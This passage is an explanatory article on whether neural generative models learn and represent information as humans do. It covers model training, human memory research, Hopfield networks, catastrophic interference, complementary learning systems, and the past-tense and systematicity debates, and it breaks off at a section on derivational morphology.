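# Do neural generative models learn and represent information as people do?

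## What learning and representing mean for models and for people

Generative models are computer systems that train on many examples and then produce new items of the same kind. The language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini produce text. Many image generators are diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step. Nearly all of these systems are artificial neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose result depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers. The idea of such networks came from the study of the brain. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) recounts that in 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described each nerve cell as a logic device that is either on or off, and argued that a network of such cells could carry out simple calculations.

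Developers train generative models mostly on human work, such as books, web pages, photographs and drawings. Some researchers think this training has led the models to store and use information in ways that people share. Others think the models imitate human work fluently through mechanisms unlike those of people, and some critics go further and say that the models copy rather than learn. Much of the disagreement is about the words "learn" and "represent", which have a fairly definite meaning for a neural network and a less definite one for a person.

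### How a model learns

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In training, the network receives a stretch of real text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Chandra Sripada, a philosopher and psychiatrist at the University of Michigan, gives the example "I like to have my coffee with sugar and..." in Mindscape's *Chandra Sripada on How LLMs and Humans Are Cognitive Cousins* (2026), a podcast interview. Early in training the network may favour some odd continuation, such as "butter". The text in fact goes on with "cream", and the training program turns the miss into a number:

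error = −log *p*(actual next token, given the tokens before it)

If the network gave "cream" a probability of 0.01, the error (with natural logarithms) is about 4.6; at a probability of 0.5 it is about 0.7. The program then calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each adjustable number in the network would have reduced the error, and moves each number a tiny step in the better direction. This procedure, called gradient descent, runs over text on the scale of the internet and adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers or more in the largest models. No one programs in what a noun is or what people put in coffee. To write, the finished model picks a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text, and starts again with the longer text.

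A diffusion model learns to estimate the noise added to an image. The training program takes an image, usually with its caption, and mixes in random noise, sometimes a little and sometimes so much that the picture vanishes. If *x* is the image and *ε* the noise, the mixture is *ax* + *bε*, where *a* shrinks and *b* grows as the noise gets heavier. The network receives the mixture, the caption and the noise level, and estimates *ε*. The error is the average squared difference between the estimate and the actual noise, and gradient descent adjusts the network to reduce it, as it does for text. To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise, removes part of the noise the network estimates, and repeats this until an image is left.

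In both cases the adjustable numbers are the weights, or parameters, which developers normally freeze when they release a model. Activations are the numbers the network computes while it processes a particular input, and they differ for every input. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each token has its own running list of activations. Each layer makes a small change to that list, and components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. When a pattern of activations carries information about something (that a word is plural, say, or that the text is about Paris) and later layers use that information, researchers call the pattern a representation.

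The difference matters because a model can acquire information in two places, its weights and its prompt. The fact that Michael Jordan plays basketball is stored in the weights, and retrieving it takes very little processing. Now suppose the prompt reads "Albert Einstein is German, Mahatma Gandhi is Indian, Marie Curie is". Most descriptions of Curie would continue with "a scientist", but a language model gives a nationality because it has inferred the task from the two examples. This is called in-context learning. It doesn't change the weights, so the model loses what it learned once the text is removed.

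Predicting text does not by itself make a helpful assistant, so developers fine-tune the model by training it further on examples of good answers. They also ask people which of several answers they prefer, and use reinforcement learning, which trains the model on a score instead of the correct next token, to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics and programming, has encouraged models to write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer. Sripada thinks prediction supplies the building blocks and reinforcement assembles them into organised, goal-directed behaviour. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) argue in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* that human feedback adjusts statistical tendencies and gives the model no goals of its own. Both sides agree on the computation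 but disagree about whether a sufficiently organised tendency should be called a goal.

### What people keep and how they recall it

The psychologist Endel Tulving distinguished episodic memory, which holds events from one's own life with their time and place, from semantic memory, which holds general knowledge and meanings with no need to recall where they came from. *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* (Arruda and Quian Quiroga, 2026) introduces this distinction with the example of a pupil whose teacher points to a map and says that Paris is the capital of France. For a while the pupil can remember the classroom and the teacher's voice, but years later only the fact is left.

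Much of the evidence for the distinction came from brain injuries. To treat the epilepsy of a patient known as H.M., surgeons removed tissue on both sides of his brain from the medial temporal lobe, the region that contains the hippocampus. He could no longer form new memories, yet did about as well as other people on tests of semantic memory. He also knew of a birthday party from years before the operation, but could not say where it took place or who came. But the border between the two kinds of memory is not sharp. Arruda and Quian Quiroga think they differ more deeply in the links they make. Semantic memory arranges things in orderly hierarchies (an apple is a fruit, a fruit is a food), while the hippocampus quickly links things that merely occurred together. They describe a hippocampal neuron that responded to pictures of an aeroplane and also to the actor Leslie Nielsen, who starred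 in the film *Airplane!* They leave open whether such a cell reflects knowledge about the film or the memory of an evening spent watching it.

In episodic memory, too, people rebuild an event from what they retained of it and what they know of such events in general, rather than replaying a recording. *A Toaster in the Bathroom* (Zoellner, Heinen and colleagues, 2025) tested these two sources against each other. Sixty men walked through a virtual apartment with 24 objects in it, half in the rooms where they belong and half in unexpected rooms, such as a toaster in the bathroom. The next day the men placed every object on a plan of the apartment. Of the 12 objects in unexpected rooms, they put on average 6.2 in the room where they had seen them, 4.1 in the room where such things belong, and the rest elsewhere. For objects the men had only walked past, errors clearly favored the expected room.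 For objects they had used in a task, a wrong answer was no more likely to be the expected room than an unrelated one. The study tested only young men and only memory for locations, but the results fit a long line of research on memory errors, in which general knowledge fills in where memory of the event is weak.

People also form concepts, categories that they can apply to new cases, from very few examples. *Fast mapping in hominids* defines fast mapping, a term from developmental psychology, as forming a hypothesis about the meaning of a new word or gesture, often after only one or a few exposures. Experiments cited in *Word learning as category formation* found that learners who meet a new word with a single example most often extend it to the everyday middle level of category, so they would take a word heard for one Dalmatian to mean "dog" rather than "Dalmatian" or "animal". When they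 see several similar examples side by side, they guess a narrower category. Gerken and Knight found that infants of 10 to 11 months can generalise from four linguistic examples under favourable conditions, a result cited in the robotics paper *Curiosity-driven development of action and language in robots through self-exploration*.

*The Geometry and Dynamics of Meaning* offers a simple mathematical account of how people might represent concepts. Each example is a point in a space whose dimensions are qualities such as size or colour, and the average of a concept's examples is its prototype. A new object belongs to the concept whose prototype is nearest. The theory translates easily to neural networks, because a list of activations is also a point in a space.

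### Four claims in one sentence

Someone who says that language models learn as people do may mean any of these things:

- Models behave like people. On the same task they give similar answers and make similar mistakes.
- Their internal representations resemble ours, so that the activations group and relate things much as human minds or brains do.
- They acquire those representations by a similar process, from comparable experience.
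- They store experience in a similar way, with some counterpart to the division between particular events and general knowledge.

One of these claims can be true while another is false. Sripada, for instance, argues that models and people have similar representations but grants that they acquire them very differently. On Sripada's rough figures, a child may need 100 million tokens of language to become fluent and a model 100 to 300 billion, which is a thousand to three thousand times as many. The answer for storage can also differ from the others. A model that repeats a passage from its training data word for word has stored something very particular, but it has no record of having read the passage on some occasion, so it has not stored an episode in Tulving's sense.

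The neuroscientist David Marr proposed three levels for studying anything that processes information, and researchers usually use them to keep such questions separate. The computational level concerns the problem a system solves and what the ideal solution would be. The algorithmic level concerns the representations and procedure the system uses, and the implementation level concerns the physical material that carries out the procedure. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) apply these levels to AI in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*.

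Marr's own example was a cash register. At the computational level it does addition, and the rules of arithmetic explain why the order in which a shopper unpacks the basket doesn't change the total. Two registers that always give the same total are the same at the computational level, but they differ at the algorithmic level if one adds decimal digits and carries the tens while the other converts prices to binary first. If the binary algorithm runs on microchips in one register and on telephone relays in another, those two differ only in hardware.

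A decimal register and a binary one give the same correct totals, but their mistakes can sometimes show which is which. Ku and colleagues report a 2024 experiment in which R. Thomas McCoy and others asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to count the letters in a list. It was correct 97% of the time when the right answer was 30, but only 17% of the time when it was 29. A person who counts one letter after another has no reason to do so much worse at 29. The researchers had predicted this kind of gap from the training objective, because a system trained to produce probable text should do better when the right answer is a common one, and people write "30" more often than "29". GPT-4 is old by now, and these results don't indicate what current systems can do, but they show how a pattern of errors can reveal a procedure that correct answers hide.

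A model may solve the same task as people, and so match them at the computational level, while using different representations or search strategies, as Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*. Even the match in behaviour depends on a linking hypothesis, an assumption about which measurement on the model corresponds to which measurement on people. One common choice is to use the model's training error for a word, which psycholinguists call surprisal, to estimate how long a reader spends on it. That has worked well for some effects, but larger models, which predict text better, do not necessarily predict reading times better. Shah and colleagues warn that a strong fit under one linking hypothesis may vanish under another.

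### Who holds which view

Sripada and the psychologist Richard Lewis, also at Michigan, are among the clearest current defenders of the view that models and people are alike. In *What AI is teaching us about the human mind*, Sutton quotes Lewis on finding "a lot more convergence" between the human mind and the new systems than one might expect. Lewis looks at which earlier words a transformer's attention heads retrieve as it processes a sentence. These patterns predict how long people look at particular words when reading, although nobody trained the models to predict this.

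Sripada's best case starts from the Stroop task, in which people see the word "red" in blue ink and have to name the ink colour. Reading is so automatic that it interferes. Sripada's group built a version for Gemma 2B, a small language model trained only to predict text. The prompt was "The crayon is red, so you say the crayon is", sometimes preceded by a rule that swapped the colour names. The researchers found one set of pathways in the network that pushed towards the automatic answer and another that applied the rule. When they made the rule very long, the model got worse only where the rule conflicted with the automatic answer, as one would expect of a person under mental load. Because this work traces causes inside the network, it addresses the warning of Shah and colleagues better than a match in scores would. But it covers only one small model and one kind of conflict, and Sripada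 told Mindscape that the interview was deliberately one-sided and settled nothing.

In *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, the linguist Shalom Lappin (2026) accepts that models match or exceed human performance on many language tasks, but argues that they do so by other means. In one experiment that Lappin reviews, people and models rated how natural sentences sounded. When the sentences had no picture beside them, the ratings of OpenAI's GPT-4o correlated with the human ones at 0.89. Adding a picture hardly affected the human ratings, but it moved the ratings of models such as Qwen2.5 towards the middle of the scale. Lappin attributes this difference to people's limited memory, which makes them filter out what they do not need, whereas a model keeps using everything in its context. If that is right, people and models reach similar answers by different procedures.

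Quattrociocchi and colleagues go much further. They describe text generation as a random walk from token to token, and list seven points at which human judgment and a model's output differ, including perception, causal reasoning and awareness of one's own uncertainty. They write that models "have no episodic memory", meaning no record of a past they have lived through. This is hard to dispute if it refers to frozen weights. Sripada instead locates a counterpart to episodic memory in the prompt, where models given a list of words favour the first and last items, as people do. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also argue more broadly that models track patterns in text and represent nothing of the world. They support this mainly with an outline of how the systems work and examples of their mistakes. Because the claim is about what the activations contain, researchers can test it by examining them.

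Quanta Magazine contrasts the hardware of brains and artificial networks. Brains have many types of cell and tangled connections, which have no equivalent in an artificial network. Hardly anyone on the other side of the debate denies this, but by Marr's reasoning it doesn't settle whether the two use similar procedures.

*Beyond Epistemia* (2026), a reply to Quattrociocchi and colleagues, objects to how they compare people with AI systems. It argues that they include a person's body, society and institutions on the human side but only the text-generating network on the AI side, so part of the gap comes from their premises. Quattrociocchi and colleagues do discuss search tools and external memory modules, but they think these make the answers more convincing without making the system know more. A chatbot that saves dated notes on earlier conversations and consults them later is a hard case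 for both sides. Its weights contain nothing of those conversations, so whether it remembers them depends on whether the notes count as part of the system. A similar question arises for people who keep diaries.

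## Early neural networks as models of human memory, 1982 to 1995

Human memory doesn't seem to work like a computer database or a filing cabinet, which *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) gives as the standard metaphors for it. In these metaphors, the mind stores a literal copy of each item and later retrieves it. But when people are asked for an actor who is intelligent and a politician, many quickly come up with a name, even if they think one of the descriptions is false. A computer files each item at a numbered address and needs that address to find the item again. It can instead search everything it holds for the best match, but this takes much more computation when the description may contain errors, because a mismatch no longer rules an item out.

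Neural networks offered an alternative to the idea that each memory has its own location. In a network of simple units, an item is a pattern of activity across the units. When the pattern is inactive, the network keeps only the connection strengths that allow it to produce the pattern again, and every connection helps to store many patterns. Theorists had built such networks since the late 1960s, but the early ones were linear, so each output was a weighted sum of the inputs. A cue made of 60% of one stored stimulus and 40% of another therefore produced a meaningless 60–40 mixture of the two responses.

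### Hopfield's associative memory

Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, described a network that works as a memory. He wanted a memory that could retrieve the full reference to a physics paper by Kramers and Wannier from the fragment "& Wannier, (1941)", and ideally from the misspelt "Vannier, (1941)".

The network has *N* units, each either on (1) or off (0). Every unit connects to every other, and *T*ᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection between units *i* and *j*. To store a set of patterns, Hopfield set each connection to

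*T*ᵢⱼ = Σ (2*V*ᵢ − 1)(2*V*ⱼ − 1), summed over the stored patterns, with *T*ᵢᵢ = 0

where *V*ᵢ is the state of unit *i* in a pattern. The expression 2*V* − 1 equals +1 for a unit that is on and −1 for one that is off. So each pattern adds 1 to a connection if it puts the two units in the same state, and subtracts 1 if it puts them in different states. The rule follows a proposal that the psychologist Donald Hebb made in 1949, that connections between nerve cells change when the cells are active together. Unlike gradient descent it uses no error signal, and it needs to see each pattern only once.

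To recall, the network starts from a cue and the units take turns in random order. Each unit adds up the strengths of its connections to the units that are currently on. It switches on if the sum is positive and off if the sum is negative. Hopfield proved that this process must come to rest by defining a quantity he treated like the energy of a physical system:

*E* = −½ Σ *T*ᵢⱼ*V*ᵢ*V*ⱼ, summed over all pairs *i* ≠ *j*

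When unit *i* changes by Δ*V*ᵢ, the energy *E* changes by −Δ*V*ᵢ times the unit's summed input. A unit switches on only when this sum is positive and off only when it is negative, so every switch lowers *E*. Because the network has a finite number of states, *E* cannot fall forever, and the network stops at a low point where no unit will switch. Ideally, each stored pattern is one of these low points, and the network reaches it when started from a damaged version.

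Six units are enough to show this by hand. If the network stores the single pattern 1 0 1 1 0 1, the connections among units 1, 3, 4 and 6 are +1, the connection between units 2 and 5 is also +1, and all the others are −1. The pattern is then damaged by switching unit 2 on and unit 3 off, and the units update one at a time, in order.

| Turn | Sum arriving at the unit | State afterwards | Energy |
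|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1 1 0 1 0 1 | 0 |
| Unit 1 | −1 + 1 + 1 = +1, stays on | 1 1 0 1 0 1 | 0 |
| Unit 2 | −1 − 1 − 1 = −3, switches off | 1 0 0 1 0 1 | −3 |
| Unit 3 | +1 + 1 + 1 = +3, switches on | 1 0 1 1 0 1 | −6 |

Units 4, 5 and 6 receive inputs of +3, −4 and +3 and do not change. The network has recovered the pattern without comparing the cue with a stored copy.

The same six units also have a stable state that nobody stored, the mirror image 0 1 0 0 1 0. Units 2 and 5 keep each other on, while every other unit receives −2 and stays off. Hopfield thought this symmetry inessential and counted mirror images among the assigned memories, but there were other unplanned stable states. When he stored five random patterns in 30 units and started from random states, about 85% of runs ended in an assigned memory, 5% ended very near one, and 10% ended in stable states "of no obvious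 meaning". Researchers now call these spurious states.

Some spurious states are blends of stored patterns. If a large network stores three unrelated patterns, one such blend gives each unit the value that it has in at least two of the three. This state agrees with each stored pattern at about three-quarters of the units, so all three patterns influence the network about equally. Each unit therefore takes the majority value, which it already has, and the network stays in the blended state. Researchers have recently returned to associative memory to explain how diffusion models trained on particular pictures can produce others.

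A network of *N* units can store only a limited number of patterns before they interfere too much with each other. When the network is in one of its *n* stored patterns, that pattern adds about *N*/2 to the sum at each unit, in the right direction. The other patterns add noise with a typical size of √((*n* − 1)*N*/2). For 10 patterns in 100 units, these values are 50 and about 21, so a given unit has a little under a 1% chance of being pushed the wrong way. The limit depends on the ratio of patterns to units, and Hopfield put it at about 0.15*N* patterns. With 5 patterns in 100 units, recall was almost always exact. With 15, about half the patterns were recalled with fewer than five errors, and the rest changed into quite different patterns.

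Similar patterns also interfered with each other. Hopfield stored seven random patterns in 100 units, then added an eighth that resembled one of them. When the two differed at 30 units, the network usually kept both, but when they differed at 10, they often merged. Adding patterns beyond the network's capacity eventually made all of them irretrievable. Hopfield found that limiting the size of each connection prevented this, but the network then kept only recent patterns. Neither outcome is much like human memory, since people keep learning for decades and still remember a good deal from childhood.

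When Hopfield overloaded a 100-unit network with 500 patterns, none was stable, but he could usually tell a stored pattern from a new one, because the units switched faster at first when the starting pattern was unfamiliar. This result is closer to human experience, since people often recognise things they could not have recalled.

### Distributed representations

Rumelhart, McClelland and their colleagues took up these ideas in the 1980s under the name parallel distributed processing (PDP) and applied them to much of psychology, including how children learn the English past tense. In a distributed representation, a pattern over many units stands for each thing, and each unit helps represent many things, whereas in a local representation one unit stands for one thing.

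Hinton and colleagues give the example of someone who learns that chimpanzees like onions and will probably then think it more likely that gorillas do. A network with one unit for chimpanzees and another for gorillas needs an extra process to make this inference. With distributed representations, the two animals have similar patterns of activity, so changing the connections from the chimpanzee units also changes the network's output for gorillas. If the network then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, further changes cancel the link between onions and the part of the pattern that all apes share, leaving the liking for onions associated with the features peculiar to chimpanzees.

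Sharing units can also make a representation more precise. Suppose each unit responds to any feature within a zone of radius *r*, and the zones overlap. The set of active units changes whenever the feature crosses a zone's boundary, and it crosses more boundaries when the zones are larger. In a space of *k* dimensions, with *n* units, the accuracy is proportional to *n r*^(*k*−1). An edge in three-dimensional space takes six numbers to describe, so doubling the radius makes the code 32 times as accurate. The gain disappears when many features crowd together, because the active units no longer show which features are present.

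Distributed networks also fail gradually, because each memory is spread across many connections and losing some of them makes all the memories a little worse. Hopfield removed one direction from every two-way connection, so that unit *i* could influence unit *j* but not the reverse. The network made more errors but still settled into stable states, and he calculated that the signal-to-noise ratio fell by a factor of about 1.4.

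Hinton and colleagues treat remembering in such a system as a kind of inference. The network settles on the pattern that best fits both the cue and its connections, whether or not that pattern ever occurred. They describe a "confabulation" as a pattern that became stable only because the network stored several others, and note that the person remembering may be unable to tell it from a real memory. The errors in the virtual-apartment experiment resemble confabulations only loosely, because the men's mistakes followed sensible knowledge about toasters and kitchens, while a spurious state in Hopfield's network need not be plausible.

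McClelland and Rumelhart (1985), in *Distributed Memory and the Representation of General and Specific Information*, proposed that one such network could hold both general knowledge and particular examples. Each experience changes the connections slightly, and what the experiences have in common builds up. This explained how semantic memory might grow out of events without a separate store. But the overlap that lets knowledge spread from chimpanzees to gorillas also lets new learning damage old learning. Hinton and colleagues knew this and thought that very small changes to very many connections would keep the damage slight.

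### Catastrophic interference

In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a network on two sets of sums, one after the other. They used backpropagation, the usual way to calculate the weight changes for gradient descent in a network with several layers. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes the experiment. The network first trained on 17 sums in which one of the numbers was 1, until it answered them all correctly, and then only on 17 sums involving the number 2. Accuracy on the first set fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of the new training, to 1% after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth. Roger Ratcliff independently found the same effect in networks of several sizes and types.

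The network forgets because training adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the current examples. When the old sums are not among those examples, errors on them no longer affect the weights. French adds that the loss can be sudden because even a small change in the weights can sometimes destroy what the network had learned.

People forget much more gradually. In 1959 Barnes and Underwood had people learn a list of word pairs, then a second list that paired the same first words with new ones. If the first list paired "locomotive" with "dishtowel", the second might pair it with "banana". McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a similar task, with extra input units to indicate which list was in use. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) compare the two results in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*. People could still recall more than half of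 the first list after their learning of the second had levelled off. The network had lost virtually all of the first list before it got a single item of the second right.

The contrast is real but less absolute than these figures suggest. Networks that seem to have forgotten everything can often relearn the old material very quickly, so some of it must survive in the weights, though French reports later work in which more was lost. Animals can also lose earlier learning. Rats that learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8, took as long to switch back to 40 seconds as they had taken to switch to 8. Rats that had learned both intervals together could switch between them quickly. *Catastrophic Interference in Human Motor Learning* (1995) reports that people learning movements also showed catastrophic interference under some conditions but not others.

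Several researchers tried to repair the network itself. French reduced the overlap between patterns by training the network to use only a few active units for each item. This protected old learning but made the network generalise less from one pattern to another. *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* describes Hetherington's remedy of first training the network on many similar items. This works best when the material has a regular structure, unlike arbitrary word pairs, because a new example then resembles what the network has already learned.

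### A fast store and a slow learner

McClelland and colleagues suggested that if a single network cannot learn quickly without losing what it learned before, that may be why the brain has two learning systems. In their theory of complementary learning systems, the hippocampus quickly learns particular events, and the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, slowly learns what many events have in common.

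The neocortex represents an event as a pattern of activity across many cells. The hippocampus stores a compressed version in a small number of cells that respond to specific combinations of elements, so the stored patterns for similar events overlap little. Later, part of the event can reactivate the whole hippocampal pattern, much as a cue does in Hopfield's network, and pathways back to the neocortex recreate the original activity. This reactivation also happens during rest and sleep. Each replay changes the neocortical connections a little, until the neocortex can produce the memory without the hippocampus.

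The theory explains a pattern in amnesia. Damage to the hippocampal system harms recent memories most and can leave very old ones apparently intact, and in severe human cases the affected period reaches back 15 years or more. Simple fading would not produce this pattern. In one experiment, rats showed no sign of remembering a frightening experience if they lost the hippocampus to surgery within a day of it, but remembered it much better if the surgery came later. The evidence for replay came from recordings of 50 to 100 hippocampal cells at once. Cells that fired together while a rat explored a place tended to fire together again when it slept afterwards, but had not done so in sleep before the exploration. In 1995 there was still little direct evidence that such replay reached the neocortex.

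To show why the neocortex should learn slowly, McClelland and colleagues used a network that Rumelhart had designed to learn facts about plants and animals, such as that a robin can grow, move and fly. After 200 passes through the facts, it separated plants from animals, and after 500 it also separated birds from fish and trees from flowers. They then taught it that a penguin is a bird that swims and cannot fly. When they trained it on the penguin alone, it learned quickly but began to treat other animals, and to some extent plants, as swimmers that could not fly. When they mixed the penguin with the old facts, it learned much more slowly but kept almost all of its old knowledge. They proposed that the brain mixes new memories with old ones through replay.

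H.M.'s birthday party, which he knew had happened but could not place, is harder for the theory to explain. McClelland and colleagues expected the neocortex to take over memories of events as well as facts, so H.M. should have kept his memory of an event from years before his operation. However, they allow that replay may repeat the gist of an event without its time and place, in which case only the gist would last. That could explain the birthday party, but it also makes the theory harder to refute. In a later paper, McClelland linked catastrophic interference from rapid learning more closely to conflict between new information and what the network already holds, as with the penguin.

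### Which parts a present-day model has

The weights of a language model match the slow learner quite well. Gradient descent changes them in tiny steps, developers mix texts on all subjects during training, and the resulting representations are distributed. But *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that deep networks still tend to forget what they had learned when they train on something new. The enormous first round of training should reduce this forgetting, as it did for Hetherington, and experiments on fine-tuning show how much it helps.

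The prompt is the nearest thing a language model has to a hippocampus, and Sripada also looks there for a counterpart to episodic memory. A model that reads "locomotive–banana" once in its prompt can repeat the pair immediately without forgetting anything it already knew. But the prompt keeps the text itself instead of a compressed version.

An ordinary language model lacks a link between its fast store and its weights, as no process replays a finished conversation into the weights. Developers can mix new text into a later training run, which is a kind of interleaved learning, but they choose the text and train the model from outside. Saved notes extend only the fast store. In this respect, a model with frozen weights is more limited than patients with damage like H.M.'s, who could still gradually learn new skills, such as tracing a figure they saw only in a mirror.

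## Rules or analogy in language learning, from 1986

Rumelhart and McClelland wanted their networks to explain language as well as memory. Language looked harder, because speakers constantly produce forms they have never heard. In 1958 Jean Berko got children to use an invented verb, "rick", and found that they tended to say "ricked" for the past. Children also make errors that they cannot have copied from adults. A child who has correctly said "went" for months starts to say "goed", later "wented" as well, and over several years returns to "went". The usual explanation was that the child first memorises a few common forms, then discovers the rule "add -ed" and applies it too widely, and finally learns the exceptions.

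In 1986 Rumelhart and McClelland, in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, described a network that went through much the same stages as children, although no part of it contained the rule. They compared it to a honeycomb. A rule can describe the regular cells, but the cells form because balls of wax press on one another, without the rule being stored anywhere.

### The past-tense network

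The network received the sounds of a verb and had to produce the sounds of its past tense. Its input units were either on or off and had no order, so Rumelhart and McClelland had to encode the order of the sounds in the units themselves. They first split each word into overlapping triples of sounds, so "came" becomes start–k–a, k–a–m and a–m–end. With 35 sounds there are 42,875 possible triples, too many for the computers of the time. They therefore described each sound by a few features, such as whether it is a vowel and where in the mouth the speaker forms it, and let each unit stand for a triple of features. One unit was on whenever a word contained a vowel between two consonants that block the airflow through the mouth, as in "came".

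This left 460 units for the verb and 460 for its past tense, with a connection from every input unit to every output unit. Verbs that sound alike share many units, so what the network learned about one carried over to the other, as with the chimpanzees and gorillas of Hinton and colleagues. Each output unit added up the weights from the active input units and switched on with the probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(sum − threshold)/*T*))

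where *T* sets how random the choice is. If a unit stayed off when it should have been on, the program raised the weights from all the active inputs by one step and lowered the threshold. If it came on wrongly, the program did the reverse.

Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, presenting each verb ten times. They then added 410 less common verbs, 334 of them regular, and ran through all 420 another 190 times. The network had been doing well on the common irregular verbs, but its performance on them dropped as soon as the new verbs were added. For about twenty rounds it favoured forms like "goed" over the correct ones. Then it slowly recovered, and by the end it made almost no errors.

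A toy version with eight input and eight output units shows the cause. It had to learn 17 pairs that followed a rule and one that broke it. At first, nearly every correction pushed the weights towards the rule, outweighing the corrections from the exception. Once the network got the 17 regular pairs right, they produced few corrections, so the remaining errors on the exception could change the weights.

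The network's errors also changed as children's do. As training went on, errors like "wented" became more common relative to errors like "goed", as Stan Kuczaj had observed in children. On 86 verbs it had never seen, the network got more than 90% of the sound features right. It produced both "weeped" and "wept" for "weep", and both "clinged" and "clung" for "cling".

### What Pinker and Prince got right

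Pinker and Prince's *On Language and Connectionism* (1988) criticized the network at length. Its most damaging objection was that the share of regular verbs in the training data jumped from 20% to 80% exactly when the network began to make errors. In Roger Brown's records of three children, Pinker and Prince found that about half of the children's verbs were regular at every stage, with no rise before the first errors like "goed". So the network reproduced the children's curve because its designers had changed its input abruptly. Pinker and Prince also sketched a simple rule learner whose candidate rules gained strength with each example and competed with one another. It too would go through a phase of overusing "-ed", so the curve could not have distinguished rules from networks even with a realistic training schedule.

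Other objections were about what the network could represent. It received only sounds, so it had to give "ring" and "wring" the same past tense, although English has "rang" and "wrung". Speakers say that a hockey player "high-sticked" the goalie because the verb comes from the noun "stick", but the network's input didn't include this information. A set of triples also loses information if a word contains the same triple twice. The network also failed badly on some test verbs, giving no clear answer for "jump" or "soak" and producing "membled" as the past tense of "mail".

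All of these objections hold against the 1986 network, but several depend on its design. A language model reads whole sentences, which usually make clear whether a bell rang or someone wrung out a towel. Pinker and Prince also wanted to show that people have a rule for regular verbs and a separate memory for irregular ones, but the failures of one small network could not establish that. Twenty-five years later, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) thought it unclear who had won, but noted that research on language had adopted the network's central idea, that speakers learn from the statistics of what they hear.

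### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument from systematic thought

In the same year and journal, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn made a more general argument, with four premises, that applies to any network regardless of its training.

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. A person who had learned a language from a phrase book might know one sentence and not the other, but no one's thinking is like that.
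2. The best explanation is that thoughts are built from parts. The thought contains symbols for John, for loving and for the girl, and its structure settles who loves whom. A mind that can build one of the two thoughts has everything it needs to build the other.
3. If a network has no structured symbols, each thought is just a unit or pattern with connections to others. A network could then have the first thought and lack the second, so the theory leaves it a mystery why people always have both.
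4. If a network does have structured symbols, it is one way of running a symbol system, much as microchips are one way of running a program. The psychology would then lie in the program.

Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that networks either are wrong as theories of the mind or describe only its hardware, Marr's implementation level.

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky replied that a network could have structure without containing literal symbols. In his example, subtracting the pattern of activity for an empty cup from the pattern for a cup with coffee leaves a pattern that represents coffee only as it appears in a cup, a brown liquid touching porcelain. He then developed a general method, the tensor product, for combining things with the roles they play.

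A toy case shows how it works. Let John be the list (1, 2) and the girl (3, 1), and let the role of lover be (0.6, 0.8) and the role of loved one (0.8, −0.6). To put a person in a role, multiply every number in the person's list by every number in the role's list, which gives a small grid. Adding the grids for John as lover and the girl as loved one gives

3  −1
2  1

Multiplying each row by the lover's list and adding the products gives 3 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 1 and 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. The result, (1, 2), is John's list, so John is the lover. The opposite thought has a different grid (2.6 and 1.8 above 2.2 and −0.4), and the same calculation on it gives the girl. The structure can be fully recovered even though no single number in either grid stands for John.

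Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin answered in 1990 that John's list is not physically present in the grid and so cannot cause anything. They added that a network can use such a scheme but need not, so Smolensky had shown that systematic networks are possible without explaining why human thought is always systematic. The second objection seems more serious, but symbols alone don't guarantee systematic thought either, since someone could write a symbolic program that accepts "John loves the girl" and rejects "the girl loves John". Both sides need to explain how a mind comes to be systematic, and for networks that means asking what they learn from their training.

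### Lake and Baroni's invented commands

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested this in 2018 with a small artificial language of commands. "Jump twice", for example, meant the action sequence JUMP JUMP. They trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, on some of the commands and tested them on the rest. When they split the commands at random, the networks got over 99% of the new ones right. The networks failed two other tests, as Fodor and Pylyshyn would have expected. In one, the training commands included "jump" only on its own, along with many combinations of other verbs such as "walk twice" and "look left and run". The networks then got about 1% of commands such as "jump twice" right at best. In the other, the test commands needed longer action sequences than any in training, and the best network got about a fifth right.

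In 2023 Lake and Baroni reported a network that combined newly learned words about as well as people did. They taught people a few invented words using coloured circles. If "dax" means a red circle and "dax fep" means three red circles, the learner has to work out what "fep" does to other words. People answered about 81% of the new combinations correctly. The network, a standard transformer, got about 82% and made some of the same kinds of mistakes. But it had first trained on many small puzzles, each with new word meanings, so it could do well only by learning how to combine words from a few examples. It still failed on sequences longer than those in its training.

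Both experiments used small networks trained from scratch, so they don't show what current language models can do. But the 2023 network is a partial answer to premise 3, because nothing in its architecture was specific to combining symbols. It learned that skill from training that Lake and Baroni had designed to teach it, so the experiment didn't show what a network would learn from ordinary text.

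### "Cormasivity" or "cormasiveness"

In *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024; published in PNAS in 2025), Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues studied ordinary training using a problem similar to the past tense. English turns adjectives into nouns with "-ity" or "-ness". Adjectives in "-able" nearly always take "-ity" and those in "-ish" take "-ness", but those in "-ive" and "-ous" vary ("sensitivity", "aggressiveness"). This variation helps distinguish rules from analogy, which make the same predictions wherever language is perfectly regular.

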